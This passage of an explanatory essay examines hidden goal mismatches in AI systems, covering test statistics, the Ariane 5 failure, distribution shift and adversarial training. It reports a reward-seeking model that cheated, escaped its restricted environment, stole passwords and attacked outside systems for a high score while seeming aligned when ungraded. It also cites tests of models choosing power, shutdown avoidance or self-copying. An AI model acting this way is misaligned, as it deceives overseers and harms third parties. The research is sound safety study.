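Outsiders also act on what they expect a system to do. Suppose a company uses an assistant to handle ransom demands from hackers who lock the company's files. Paying costs 10, and restoring the files without paying costs 50. The designers want the assistant to minimise the loss from each demand, so they want it to pay, but training gave it the proxy goal of never paying. Hackers who can predict what an assistant will do attack only companies whose assistants pay, each of which is attacked about three times a year.

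This assistant never receives a demand, so it never meets the divergent case and never does anything its designers would object to. But if it had the intended goal, the company would lose 30 a year. The mismatch therefore has a real effect, and a welcome one. The refusal works like a threat that is so credible that nobody has to carry it out. (Had the designers asked for the lowest total loss over the years, refusing would have been right by their goal too, and the mismatch would disappear.)

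Whether the mismatch itself deters the hackers depends on how they form their expectations. If they study the assistant, they stay away because it really would refuse. If they instead rely on a press release in which the company promises never to pay, their belief alone deters them, and an assistant that would secretly pay is just as safe. A false belief can even keep a mismatch from showing in behaviour. If the designers want the assistant to refuse and its proxy is to pay, the case in which the two goals diverge is avoided only as long as the hackers believe the press release. Unlike the mouse, which loosened the annex door, the assistant doesn't need to influence its own future inputs for any of this to happen.

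People may also give way to a system simply because it is powerful. This is closer to the domination Sparrow describes, and it would happen whatever the system's goal was.

### Whether successors count

Hackers might steal a copy of the assistant and study it by sending it a ransom demand. The copy would then face a case where the proxy goal and the intended goal diverge, even though the company's own assistant never does. The mismatch is still latent only if the copy's situations don't count as part of the deployment. The same issue arises with the assistant's successors.

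The answer depends on whether "one system" means a single installation, a set of parameters wherever it runs, or a whole line of models. Suppose the owner copies the mouse's network into a building with scattered cheese, and the copy leaves the cheese uneaten. If each installation counts separately, the first mouse's mismatch is still latent, but it has had an actual effect, not just a counterfactual one, because the copy inherited its goal from the first mouse. If copies count as the same system, the mismatch has shown in behaviour, which violates the original stipulation that it never does.

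How broadly to define deployment depends on who is making the decision and what they are deciding. The owner of one building has good reason to look only at that building. A developer who releases a model approves one set of parameters for every place it will run, so for the developer, deployment should cover all the copies. A fine-tuned successor has different parameters, and someone can test it and judge its goal separately, so it is more natural to call it a new system and count its faults among the effects of the old one.

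Student models that learn from a system's outputs need a different answer, because producing those outputs was part of the system's own work. If the designers wanted only valid numbers, the owl-loving teacher did its job perfectly. If they wanted numbers that were safe to train on, the sequences that passed on the trait were not the best available, so the teacher's proxy goal departed from the intended goal when it wrote them. The stipulation that the two goals never diverge in deployment then fails before the student answers any questions. Carlsmith's point that helping with the next generation of AI systems is part of deployment supports this second reading.

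A mismatch could still have no effects at all. For example, the mouse could work among its bolted dispensers until its owner erased the only copy of its network, and nobody might ever have tested it, studied it or trained another model on its routes. Language models are rarely so isolated. Developers often train them on other models' outputs, and Cloud and colleagues warned, as Live Science reports, that a model misaligned at any point in development could pass its misalignment on to later versions.

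## How could anyone know that deployment will contain no divergent case?

The owner of the corner-seeking mouse can inspect the bolts that hold the cheese dispensers in place. A company that releases a language model to the public has no comparable check, because it can't list the requests people will send. Instead, it usually tests the system on many cases and, if it sees no failure, infers that none will happen in use. The strength of that inference depends on what the company had reason to believe before the tests and on how closely the tests resemble the uses.

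### A million clean tests

Suppose a system passes 1,000,000 tests without a failure, and its owner plans to use it a billion times. Assume for now that every test and every use is an independent draw from the same pool of situations, and that the tester notices every failure. Let p be the chance that the system fails on any one draw. The chance that n tests all go well is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 3 in a million, the chance of a million clean tests is about e⁻³, or 5%. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely, so statisticians call 3 in a million the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. In general, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of clean tests. At 3 failures per million uses, a billion uses would bring about 3,000 failures. The tests can't rule out that many at 95% confidence, though the actual number could be lower.

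This bound doesn't give the probability that all billion uses will go well. For that, one needs a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the tests. The uniform prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of k successes in a row is then the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over all those values, which is 1/(k + 1). To find the chance that the next m uses go well after n clean tests, we divide the chance of n + m successes in a row by the chance of n:

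(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

If a company considers every failure rate equally likely before testing, and its system then passes a million tests, the probability of a billion uses without a failure is about 0.1%. A company that starts from this prior should be almost certain that a failure is coming.

The uniform prior gives no weight to the possibility that p is exactly zero. Suppose the company instead thinks there is a 50% chance that the proxy goal and the intended goal agree exactly throughout deployment, and spreads the other 50% evenly as before. The chance that all the uses go well is now:

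[½ + ½ × 1/(n + m + 1)] / [½ + ½ × 1/(n + 1)]

This is about 99.9999%. The tests are the same, but the company now expects complete success instead of failure because it treated exact agreement as a real possibility from the start.

The higher figure is fragile, though, because it depends on spreading the other half of the probability evenly across all possible failure rates. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warn that this looks cautious but isn't. It assumes that a system with any fault fails half the time on average, and a short run of clean tests is enough to refute that. They instead look for the prior that gives the worst prediction, and prove that it puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate, low enough that a faulty system could pass the tests but high enough that it could fail later.

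In this example, the worst rate is about 8 failures in a billion uses. A system with that rate has a 99.2% chance of passing a million tests, so a clean record is only weak evidence against it, yet the system would fail about eight times in a billion uses. If the company initially gives equal probability to this rate and to zero, the chance after testing that all the uses go well is 50.2%, barely above the 50% chance of exact agreement it started with.

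| Belief before the tests | Chance that a billion uses all go well |
|---|---|
| Every failure rate equally likely | 0.1% |
| Half on exact agreement, half spread evenly | 99.9999% |
| Half on exact agreement, half on a rate of 8 in a billion | 50.2% |

Tests without failures tell us more about a short future period than a long one. Strigini and Povyakalo calculate that if a car maker starts with a 50% belief that a system has no faults, and its fleet then runs for a year without a failure, the chance of another year without one is above 80% even under the worst prior. This lower bound falls towards 50% as the future period grows. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds the same pattern with a more flexible description of prior beliefs. Over a long enough future, conservative confidence that the software won't fail falls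 to the probability that it has no faults.

Engineers can respond by releasing a system in stages, as *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes for aircraft certification. A type of aircraft may make hundreds of millions of flights over its lifetime, but flight tests before certification might provide only about a thousand. Regulators initially need confidence only about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. That experience then supports confidence in the next six months, with a larger fleet. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Bishop and colleagues have formalized this approach for self-driving cars and call it "confidence bootstrapping".

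Releasing a system in stages gives the owner a chance to withdraw it after the first failure, while few copies are in use. That is valuable if people can survive the first failure, but it doesn't make the system any more likely to go its whole lifetime without failing.

### Reasons to expect exact agreement

In the worst case, then, the conclusion depends almost entirely on how likely exact agreement was before the tests. The bolts give the mouse's owner a good reason to think it likely. Seeing them may be stronger evidence than another thousand successful runs, because they explain why the failure rate should be zero and not merely low.

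Software engineers have looked for comparable evidence about programs. Revisiting their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that careful development is evidence for a "probability of perfection". A developer who inspects a small program and proves it correct has some reason to think it contains no faults, but has learned almost nothing about whether a faulty version would fail once in a thousand uses or once in a million. Strigini and Povyakalo add that software with no faults for a certain range of demands will work for every customer whose demands fall in that range, however often each kind comes up. A low failure rate measured under one customer's operational profile is harder to apply to another customer.

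It is hard to justify a high probability that deployment will contain no divergent case. A company might point out that it built its previous systems in the same way and that none of them failed. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that such a record is weak support. Someone who starts out ignorant of how well a method works, and sees it succeed n times out of n, should give the next attempt a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success, which is 90% after eight successes out of eight. The earlier systems may also have had faults that nobody discovered, so even the count of successes is uncertain. A mathematical proof has a different weakness, because it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

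This is harder to know for a trained system, because nobody writes its goal and so there is no design to check against what the developers wanted. OpenAI has also measured misbehaviour in the everyday use of its GPT-5 models, which makes exact agreement between the proxy and intended goals very implausible across everything a chatbot does. Exact agreement is more plausible for one narrow job, or for one extreme kind of behaviour, such as trying to copy itself to an outside server. Even in those cases, a lack of observed misbehaviour isn't enough reason to assume it.

 

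### What testing can't reach

Engineers met this problem decades before language models, in software that people's lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Testers running ten copies around the clock would expect to wait about 114,000 years for a single failure, and with 10,000 copies they would expect to wait about 114 years.

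Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. An observer with no prior belief who watches a program run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will run for that long again without failing. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds to a billion more.

Removing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the common ones appear first and the rest take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini used data from tests of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, total testing time was about 22 times the average interval between failures at that point, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extended a similar trend for another program and estimated that it would need 23 repairs to be reliable enough for flight, and that finding the 23rd fault alone would take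 about 340,000 years.

Some of these obstacles are smaller for AI systems, since a company can run many copies of a language model at once. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought cheap computing had made very long test runs feasible for ordinary software. They therefore expected other doubts to matter more, such as whether the test setup is faithful and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted. If that program detects only one failure in a hundred, a million tests with no detected failure are compatible with a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

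Many of the tests may also be near-repeats of one another. If a million tests consist of 1,000 situations, each reworded 1,000 times, and the system handles every rewording alike, the tester has in effect run only 1,000 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in a million to 3 in a thousand. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may succeed or fail together, a very long run without a failure can *lower* a cautious assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit. This doesn't happen if the assessor starts by giving some probability to the system having no faults. In the paper's example, the protection system of a nuclear reactor, that probability is 70%.

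Testers need far fewer trials if they know which situations to test. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a traffic encounter too rare to test by ordinary driving, so engineers re-enact it 1,000 times on a test track. Suppose such an encounter comes up once in a million trips and the car handles all 1,000 re-enactments. The 95% upper bound on the chance of failure within the encounter is about 3 in 1,000, so the bound per trip is about 3 in a billion. Establishing the same bound by ordinary driving would take about a billion trips without a failure. The mouse's owner could likewise set up a few mazes with the cheese in the middle and quickly learn what the mouse does there. But this method covers only the divergent cases that somebody has thought of, and the tester also has to know how rare they are.

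### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A language model's answers to the same question vary between attempts, so testers can estimate the probability of a dangerous answer as well as record whether the model passed. A question that gets a safe answer on one attempt might get a dangerous one in one attempt out of 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the question's elicitation probability. They measure it for each question in a small test set and use the highest values to estimate the maximum in a much larger set.

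Their method relies on a regularity in those highest values. If p is the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds, −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one question in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.001. The value of −log p has then fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases in n would bring it to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 questions should get a dangerous answer about 2% of the time. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest values in the test set.

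One test of the method used questions designed to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 questions were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were that accurate, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the questions instead of only the most extreme ones, produced forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

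The researchers also forecast how a model would answer multiple-choice questions that let it choose to gain power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, under thousands of different standing instructions. Their estimates of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the more important cases, where no instruction in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not.

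This method improves on counting failures because it can give a warning before the first one happens. It has been shown to work only for up to a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, such as from a million tests to a billion uses. Jones and colleagues also drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source, so their results don't cover a change in what people ask.

The method is more sharply limited for proxy goals, because it relies on bad behaviour being already slightly likely in the test set and getting likelier towards the extremes. If every test maze has the cheese in the corner, the corner-seeking mouse has no chance of missing it. Its ten highest values would all be zero, leaving no trend to extend, however badly it would do with the cheese in the middle. The models that Mansurov and colleagues trained to refuse requests containing a trigger word pose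 a similar problem if no test question contains the word.

Testers can also search directly for inputs that make a system misbehave. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss behaviour that does occur. The first error is to be expected when a mismatch is latent. A successful search proves that the two goals differ on some input, but not that they differ in deployment.

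### Tests drawn from real use

All the calculations above assume that tests and uses come from the same pool. Companies often break this assumption on purpose by writing difficult or hostile test questions, and models sometimes recognize such questions as tests and behave differently. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to keep the assumption as close to true as possible. They work at OpenAI, so they could use records of real conversations with an older model. They removed the older model's last reply from each conversation, had the new model write one instead, and counted how often the new reply was bad in each of 20 ways.

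They compared these forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. Its rate estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. The models suspected they were being tested about as rarely in the replayed conversations as in real use.

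Overall, though, the method did not beat the simple assumption that the new model, GPT-5.4, would misbehave as often as the previous one. It did better mainly for behaviours whose rates had changed. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", which means using the search tool superficially as if it were a calculator. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real settings, such as how tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the real setting, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

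The sample also left out business customers, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, so it can't reveal a divergent case that arises only there. Because the new model replies to a conversation that an older model helped to create, the method also misses situations that the new model would bring about over several turns. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating more turns. That is reassuring for ordinary chat, but less so for a system that can prepare a divergent case in advance, as the mouse with the annex door can.

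Outsiders can do something similar with public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations that volunteers had contributed to the WildChat collection in 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts of misbehaviour in three recent models were within about a factor of three on average. WildChat contains few conversations involving agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, and the errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to such work were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

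Even when test conversations are representative of deployment, the size of the sample limits which behaviours testers are likely to see. Sheahan and Carroll note that with 100,000 samples, a behaviour must occur in about 0.003% of conversations for testers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This follows from the rule of 3 divided by n. A behaviour just below that threshold could occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

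### A model that behaved well when nobody was grading

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly the wrong pool of tasks can mislead. Researchers at Anthropic trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks they knew it could cheat on. It learned to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking, and became willing to do much worse for a high score. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. The version before this training never made such attacks.

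The model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader, or without a harmful option that would earn a high score. The researchers write that it is very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything is wrong. The model's proxy goal seems to be satisfying whoever or whatever is scoring the task, which apparently gives it no reason to misbehave in an ungraded conversation.

A company that saw no failures in a million ungraded conversations with this model might put the failure rate below 3 in a million, which would be a fair estimate for ungraded conversations. But if 1% of a billion deployed uses were graded tasks, and the model cheated harmfully on even a tenth of those, there would be a million failures instead of the fewer than 3,000 that the estimate implies. If customers only chatted with the model, the mismatch could stay latent.

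OpenAI reported in 2026 that it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents. It concluded that tests should match real tasks in kind and length, and built new ones from the failures it had observed. Improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. Such tests help with the next release, but developers can write them only after a mismatch has appeared. Anthropic also wrote in 2026 that finding the most worrying behaviours before release remains difficult.

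### How rare is rare enough?

Many owners only need the expected harm to be acceptable, even if some failures remain possible. Expected harm is the number of uses times the failure rate times the harm of each failure. If the mouse's owner loses one piece of cheese per failure, 3,000 failures in a billion runs do little harm, and a million clean tests are enough. If each failure does a thousand times as much harm, the tolerable failure rate is a thousand times lower, and the owner needs a billion clean tests, as many as the planned uses.

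Littlewood and Strigini explain why the aviation standard is so strict. Even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft contains many critical systems. A surgical robot might face a much weaker requirement, because even a moderately reliable robot could be safer for patients than human surgeons, who also make mistakes.

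When a single failure would be catastrophic, the worst case in the table applies, and a million clean tests barely change the chance of a failure. British guidelines for nuclear power, as Littlewood and Strigini described them in 1993, addressed this by limiting the reliability that could be claimed for any safety-critical software to a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand, whatever its test record. Plants that needed more safety had to get it from separate protective equipment.

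## What happens when deployment conditions change, and can they be held fixed?

A system's record without failures is evidence about the conditions in which it ran, and those conditions can change. On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight because of a fault in software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4. The engineers had reused the software almost unchanged, but the new rocket flew a different path.

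### A fault that Ariane 4 never triggered

The fault was in the rocket's two inertial reference systems, the units that measure its orientation and movement. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), each unit calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit format, which cannot hold numbers above 32,767. Early in flight, Ariane 5 travels horizontally much faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too large, the conversion failed and the active unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, which turned the rocket so sharply that it broke apart.

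The designers had looked for this kind of failure. They found seven variables that might cause one and protected the software against four of them. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, believing that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small. The fault was never triggered on Ariane 4.

The calculation that failed had no use in flight. It was part of a routine that aligned the unit on the launch pad and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, that extra running time let the launch team resume a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without a new 45-minute alignment. It had proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, and the board supposed that the engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well. An owner who decides not to retrain the corner-seeking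 mouse reasons the same way, and that reasoning is sound only while the mouse stays in its building.

Nobody tested the units against the new flight path, because the project's partners had agreed to leave that path out of the units' specification. The full flight simulations used software models instead of the real units. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. It also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a "declaration of limitation" stating how its design restricts its use. The mouse's declaration would be "only for mazes with the cheese in the top-left corner". Ariane's engineers could have written theirs because they had already analysed the variable, though the project's mass of documents obscured their reasoning. The developers of a system with a learned proxy often don't know which restrictions to declare.

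### What changes around an AI system

A mismatch can appear without any change to the system or its job. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats an example from Shah and colleagues, in which an assistant learns to schedule meetings for a user who likes to meet in restaurants. Then a pandemic begins, and the user would rather not meet there. Before the pandemic, "book a restaurant" and "book a place the user would like" had led to the same bookings. The date can also matter, as with the Gemini models whose outputs expressed doubt that the year was 2026.

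New tools and tasks can matter more. OpenAI's forecasts of chatbot misbehaviour, for example, were least accurate where a tool was involved. A company that gives a chatbot a web browser, a payment account or a week-long task changes the chatbot's deployment conditions, even if nobody retrains it.

A system can also change the conditions it is deployed in. A navigation app that predicts a clear road sends drivers there and makes the road busy. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this effect. It shows that if the world responds only mildly to each prediction, and some technical conditions hold, repeated retraining settles on a model that is the best one for the conditions it produces. Stable conditions are not necessarily safe, because an assistant and its users could settle into habits in which the proxy departs from the intended goal.

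*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can benefit from changing their own future inputs. A recommender, for example, can score well by learning what its users like or by making their tastes easier to predict. In the paper's experiments, learners that aimed only at immediate reward could still come to give up some of it for better situations later when an outer process repeatedly copied the best performers. Developers who choose a short-sighted goal to stop a system from influencing its future inputs therefore also need to check how they select among systems.

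The chatbots that reinforced some users' delusions in 2025 are plausibly an everyday example of AI systems that help change their own deployment conditions. Each reply influences what the user writes next, so a long conversation can drift far from anything in training. Anthropic's reward-seeking model, which broke out of its restricted environment, is a more extreme example.

### Do more options make extreme situations routine?

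In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, another part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think a superintelligence would constantly meet situations radically unlike its training, because it would have more options and could invent new ones. They grant that the AI systems of 2025 may meet such situations only occasionally. They compare a superintelligence's options to the food available in a technological civilization, almost all of which is extreme by the standards of people's ancestors, who had no ice cream.

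Their example of contraception makes the same point. For thousands of generations, few situations separated people's desires from reproduction, and then reliable contraception did so on a huge scale. The shift was also self-induced, because people who wanted sex without children had a reason to invent contraception.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that a system whose objective leaves out some variables will often push those variables to extreme values. Suppose an assistant divides a budget of 100 between advertising and safety checks, and its proxy goal gives 3 points for each unit spent on advertising and 1 point for each unit spent on checks. It will spend all 100 on advertising and nothing on checks. When the goal and limits are linear, as they are here, a theorem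 guarantees that if there is a best solution, at least one lies at a corner of the permitted region.

The guarantee doesn't extend to goals with diminishing returns. If advertising is instead worth ten times the square root of the amount spent, the best plan is to spend 25 on advertising and 75 on checks. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that something like the linear result tends to hold in practice anyway. Carlsmith finds the footnote notably insufficient and wants a more rigorous account of when the pattern applies. An extreme solution also need not be a divergent case. The top-left corner is an extreme of the maze, and in the bolted building that is where the cheese is.

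Carlsmith's main reply is that the shift from safe situations to dangerous ones need not be large. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares describe a plausible future but not an inevitable one. Developers might make a system more capable only while it has no real chance to go rogue, then train and test it at its new level before giving it riskier work. They might also keep training it on the tasks it performs. In the limiting case, overseers can check only a small random sample of the system's work, and the system has a chance to go rogue only because the rest goes unchecked. The unchecked tasks then look exactly like the checked ones, even to the system, so there is no distribution shift in the usual sense. If the overseers check one task in 100, however, they have a 99% chance of missing any single rogue act, so the arrangement's safety comes from what training has taught the system and very little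 from the chance of catching it.

He also doubts that evolution is a close analogy. Natural selection couldn't have made people care about genetic fitness itself, because nobody had that concept until recently, whereas language models learn concepts such as honesty early in training. Tests on prehistoric people could have clearly shown that they didn't value fitness for its own sake. He thinks new technology mainly shows that an AI system's favourite world would differ from ours, which doesn't establish whether the system would resist correction.

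Carlsmith himself gives some of the best reasons to worry about the plan of testing at each new level. In an earlier essay in the same series, he observes that safe test situations become scarcer as a system becomes more capable. A superintelligence that was good enough at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at length. Other situations can't be tested at all, such as one in which someone has really cured cancer. He calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes", because a developer who gets the generalization wrong may not get another try.

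### What would settle the dispute

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Carlsmith partly about how far a system moves from its training conditions as it becomes more capable. Developers could measure this now by giving successive models the same job and recording how often each one gets into situations unlike any in its training. A steep rise in that rate would be good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view, while if continued training kept the rate low, that would be good evidence for Carlsmith's.

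Another experiment would give the same model more options, such as more money, more permissions or new tools. Carlsmith can accept that odd behaviour would become more common, as long as it wasn't power-seeking. It would also help to know whether developers can predict the odd behaviour. Brown and Young frame this as predicting, from the stages of an agent's training, how it will act in environments it has never seen. If this worked for large models, developers could anticipate a dangerous step before taking it.

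The limited evidence is mixed. Overall, the previous model's record predicted GPT-5.4's misbehaviour about as well as OpenAI's forecasts did, which suggests that the change between those releases was small. But a modest change in the situation drastically changed the behaviour of Anthropic's reward seeker, which appeared aligned until a task came with a clear grader and a harmful way to score well.

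This makes Carlsmith's reply less reassuring. Moving the cheese changes only two squares of a maze, yet it makes the mouse fail. A small shift is safer than a large one only if it's less likely to include a case where the proxy and intended goals diverge. None of this evidence comes from a superintelligence, so it applies mainly to the systems of intermediate ability that Carlsmith cares most about.

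### Training against the worst case

Developers who can't keep conditions fixed may try to train the proxy out of the system so that changes no longer matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied when this works. In their model, a share α of training mazes and a larger share β of deployment mazes are divergent. Returns run from 0 to 1, C is the tolerance for calling a maze divergent, and training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible.

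Their theorem about ordinary training is that if α is no greater than ε, training can end with a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and whose average return by the intended goal falls short of the best by more than:

βC

The proof constructs such a policy. It acts optimally for the proxy in every maze, and in each divergent maze it picks an option that is bad by the intended goal. It loses nothing in the other training mazes and at most 1 in each divergent one, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the permitted ε. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the mazes. If α and ε are both 0.01, β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, the policy is within 0.01 of perfect in training and more than 0.45 short of perfect in deployment. The theorem establishes only that this outcome is possible. Whether training produces such a policy depends on the inductive biases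 of the training process.

The alternative is to train against the worst case. An adversary chooses the mazes where the mouse's current policy has the most regret, and the aim is to find the policy whose worst regret is smallest. This standard is called minimax expected regret. If the mouse seeks the corner, the adversary keeps placing the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to follow the cheese.

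Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that any policy within ε of the best by this standard has an average regret of at most ε in deployment, for any mixture of mazes that the adversary could have chosen. A policy that sees the whole maze can act optimally in every maze, so the smallest possible worst regret is zero, and a policy within ε of the best has a worst regret of at most ε. Its regret in deployment can't be greater than that, because the deployment mixture is one of the adversary's options. They also proved a converse, that only such policies are safe against every possible shift. If the mouse can see only part of the maze, some regret is unavoidable and the guarantee is correspondingly weaker.

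It matters that the adversary aims for high regret rather than low return, because it could lower the return by walling off the cheese. In a test with a low-return adversary, about 80% of the mazes it collected were unsolvable in most runs, and the mouse did badly even with the cheese in the corner. An unsolvable maze has zero regret because no policy could do better there, so collecting it doesn't help an adversary that aims for high regret.

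### How well it works in practice

The researchers tested the idea on three tasks in small grid mazes. The share of training mazes drawn from a mostly divergent set ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Ordinary training drew its mazes at random, while two adversarial methods stored the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trained on them repeatedly. One of these methods, ACCEL, also edited the stored mazes to make similar ones.

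In the task with the cheese in the corner, all the adversarial methods prevented the mistake when 1% of mazes were divergent, about a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. Given the exact best return for each maze, ACCEL was robust in all three tasks, even with one divergent maze in 100,000. Training for longer helped less. In the task with the dish, ordinary training with one divergent maze in 1,000 gradually stopped going wrong after 200 million steps. With fewer such mazes, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did worse than 200 million steps of most of the adversarial methods.

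The theorem assumes a perfect adversary, but the real ones were imperfect. If none of the training mazes was divergent, a method that only stored and replayed them could not find a divergent one. ACCEL could still succeed, but only if someone had allowed its edits to move the cheese. Some trained mice also had blind spots. When the researchers tried 122 cheese positions in one maze, they found squares where a mouse that did well elsewhere still failed.

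Regret is also hard to measure, because measuring it requires knowing the best possible return. In these small mazes, the researchers could calculate that return with a shortest-path algorithm. When they didn't, they estimated it as the highest return the mouse had ever achieved in the maze. This worked badly in the task where the mouse collects keys to open chests and the proxy overvalues the keys. Chests were scarce in the divergent mazes, so the mouse seldom got a high score by luck, and the estimate understated the regret. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret cannot be computed in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy, so practical methods depend on approximations. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026)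 is one attempt to find better ones.

The thresholds also depend on how the task is encoded. The mouse received each maze as a stack of grids, and the dish's position appeared in six of them, while the cheese's appeared in one. When the researchers cut this to one grid each, even ordinary training became fairly robust with few divergent mazes. The extra grids had made the dish easier to learn than the cheese.

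A major advantage of this approach is that developers don't need to know what the proxy is or where it diverges from the intended goal, because the adversary searches for the divergence. But once the adversary finds divergent cases, developers need to be able to train the system on them with a correct reward. In the code-checking example from Friedl and colleagues, the goals diverge only on faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, so the engineer can't give a correct reward. The adversary also has to be able to search every situation that occurs in deployment. Ariane's engineers would have failed to meet this requirement because they had left the new flight path out of the specification.

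### Keeping a system in approved conditions

The builders of self-driving cars restrict the conditions instead. They specify an "operational design domain", a set of conditions such as certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather, and the car is supposed to stop or hand over control when it leaves that domain. In the mouse example, the operational design domain is the building with the bolted dispensers.

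To use this method, an owner has to know some conditions where the two goals agree, but doesn't need to know everywhere they diverge. The mouse's owner can be sure of mazes with the cheese in the corner without knowing what the mouse does in others. However, the list of conditions has to include the right variable. A list that covered the maze's size, wall height and lighting, but not the position of the cheese, would rule out none of the dangerous mazes. Ariane's engineers made a similar mistake when they tested the inertial units against environmental conditions harsher than they expected on Ariane 5, but not against its flight path.

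Developers can sometimes learn which conditions to hold fixed by reading the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that had to cross a grid to a goal that was always in the top right corner and avoid lava that never moved. Its policy was a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can follow. Anyone who read the tree could see that the agent hadn't learned to reach a goal in general, and it got stuck when the researchers moved the goal and the lava. This is closer to an ordinary breakdown than to competent pursuit of a wrong goal, but an owner who read the tree would still know which conditions to hold fixed. Owners of large language models can't use this method because nobody can read those models the way a person can read a decision tree.

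A company can't list every conversation a chatbot may have, but it can limit the chatbot's tools, permissions and accounts. Carlsmith relies on such limits, which fix a system's options but not its inputs. They work better for some proxies than for others. The corner-seeking mouse has no reason to leave its building, whereas Anthropic's reward seeker broke through its restrictions when doing so would earn it a high score.

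A system also needs a safe response when it leaves its approved conditions. A car, for example, can pull over. Ariane's inertial unit detected its own error and shut down, as its specification required, and the inquiry board judged that this shutdown finally proved fatal. The unit could not restart in flight because it could not work out the rocket's orientation again. The board suggested that it could have kept giving its best estimate.

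### Noticing unfamiliar situations

Developers might rely on the system, or a separate monitor, to notice unfamiliar situations and get help, instead of using an approved list. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried this with an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game with a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent jumped over it and kept going right. They then let the agent ask an expert for help at any step. The expert was a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places. They ran each version on 1,000 levels.

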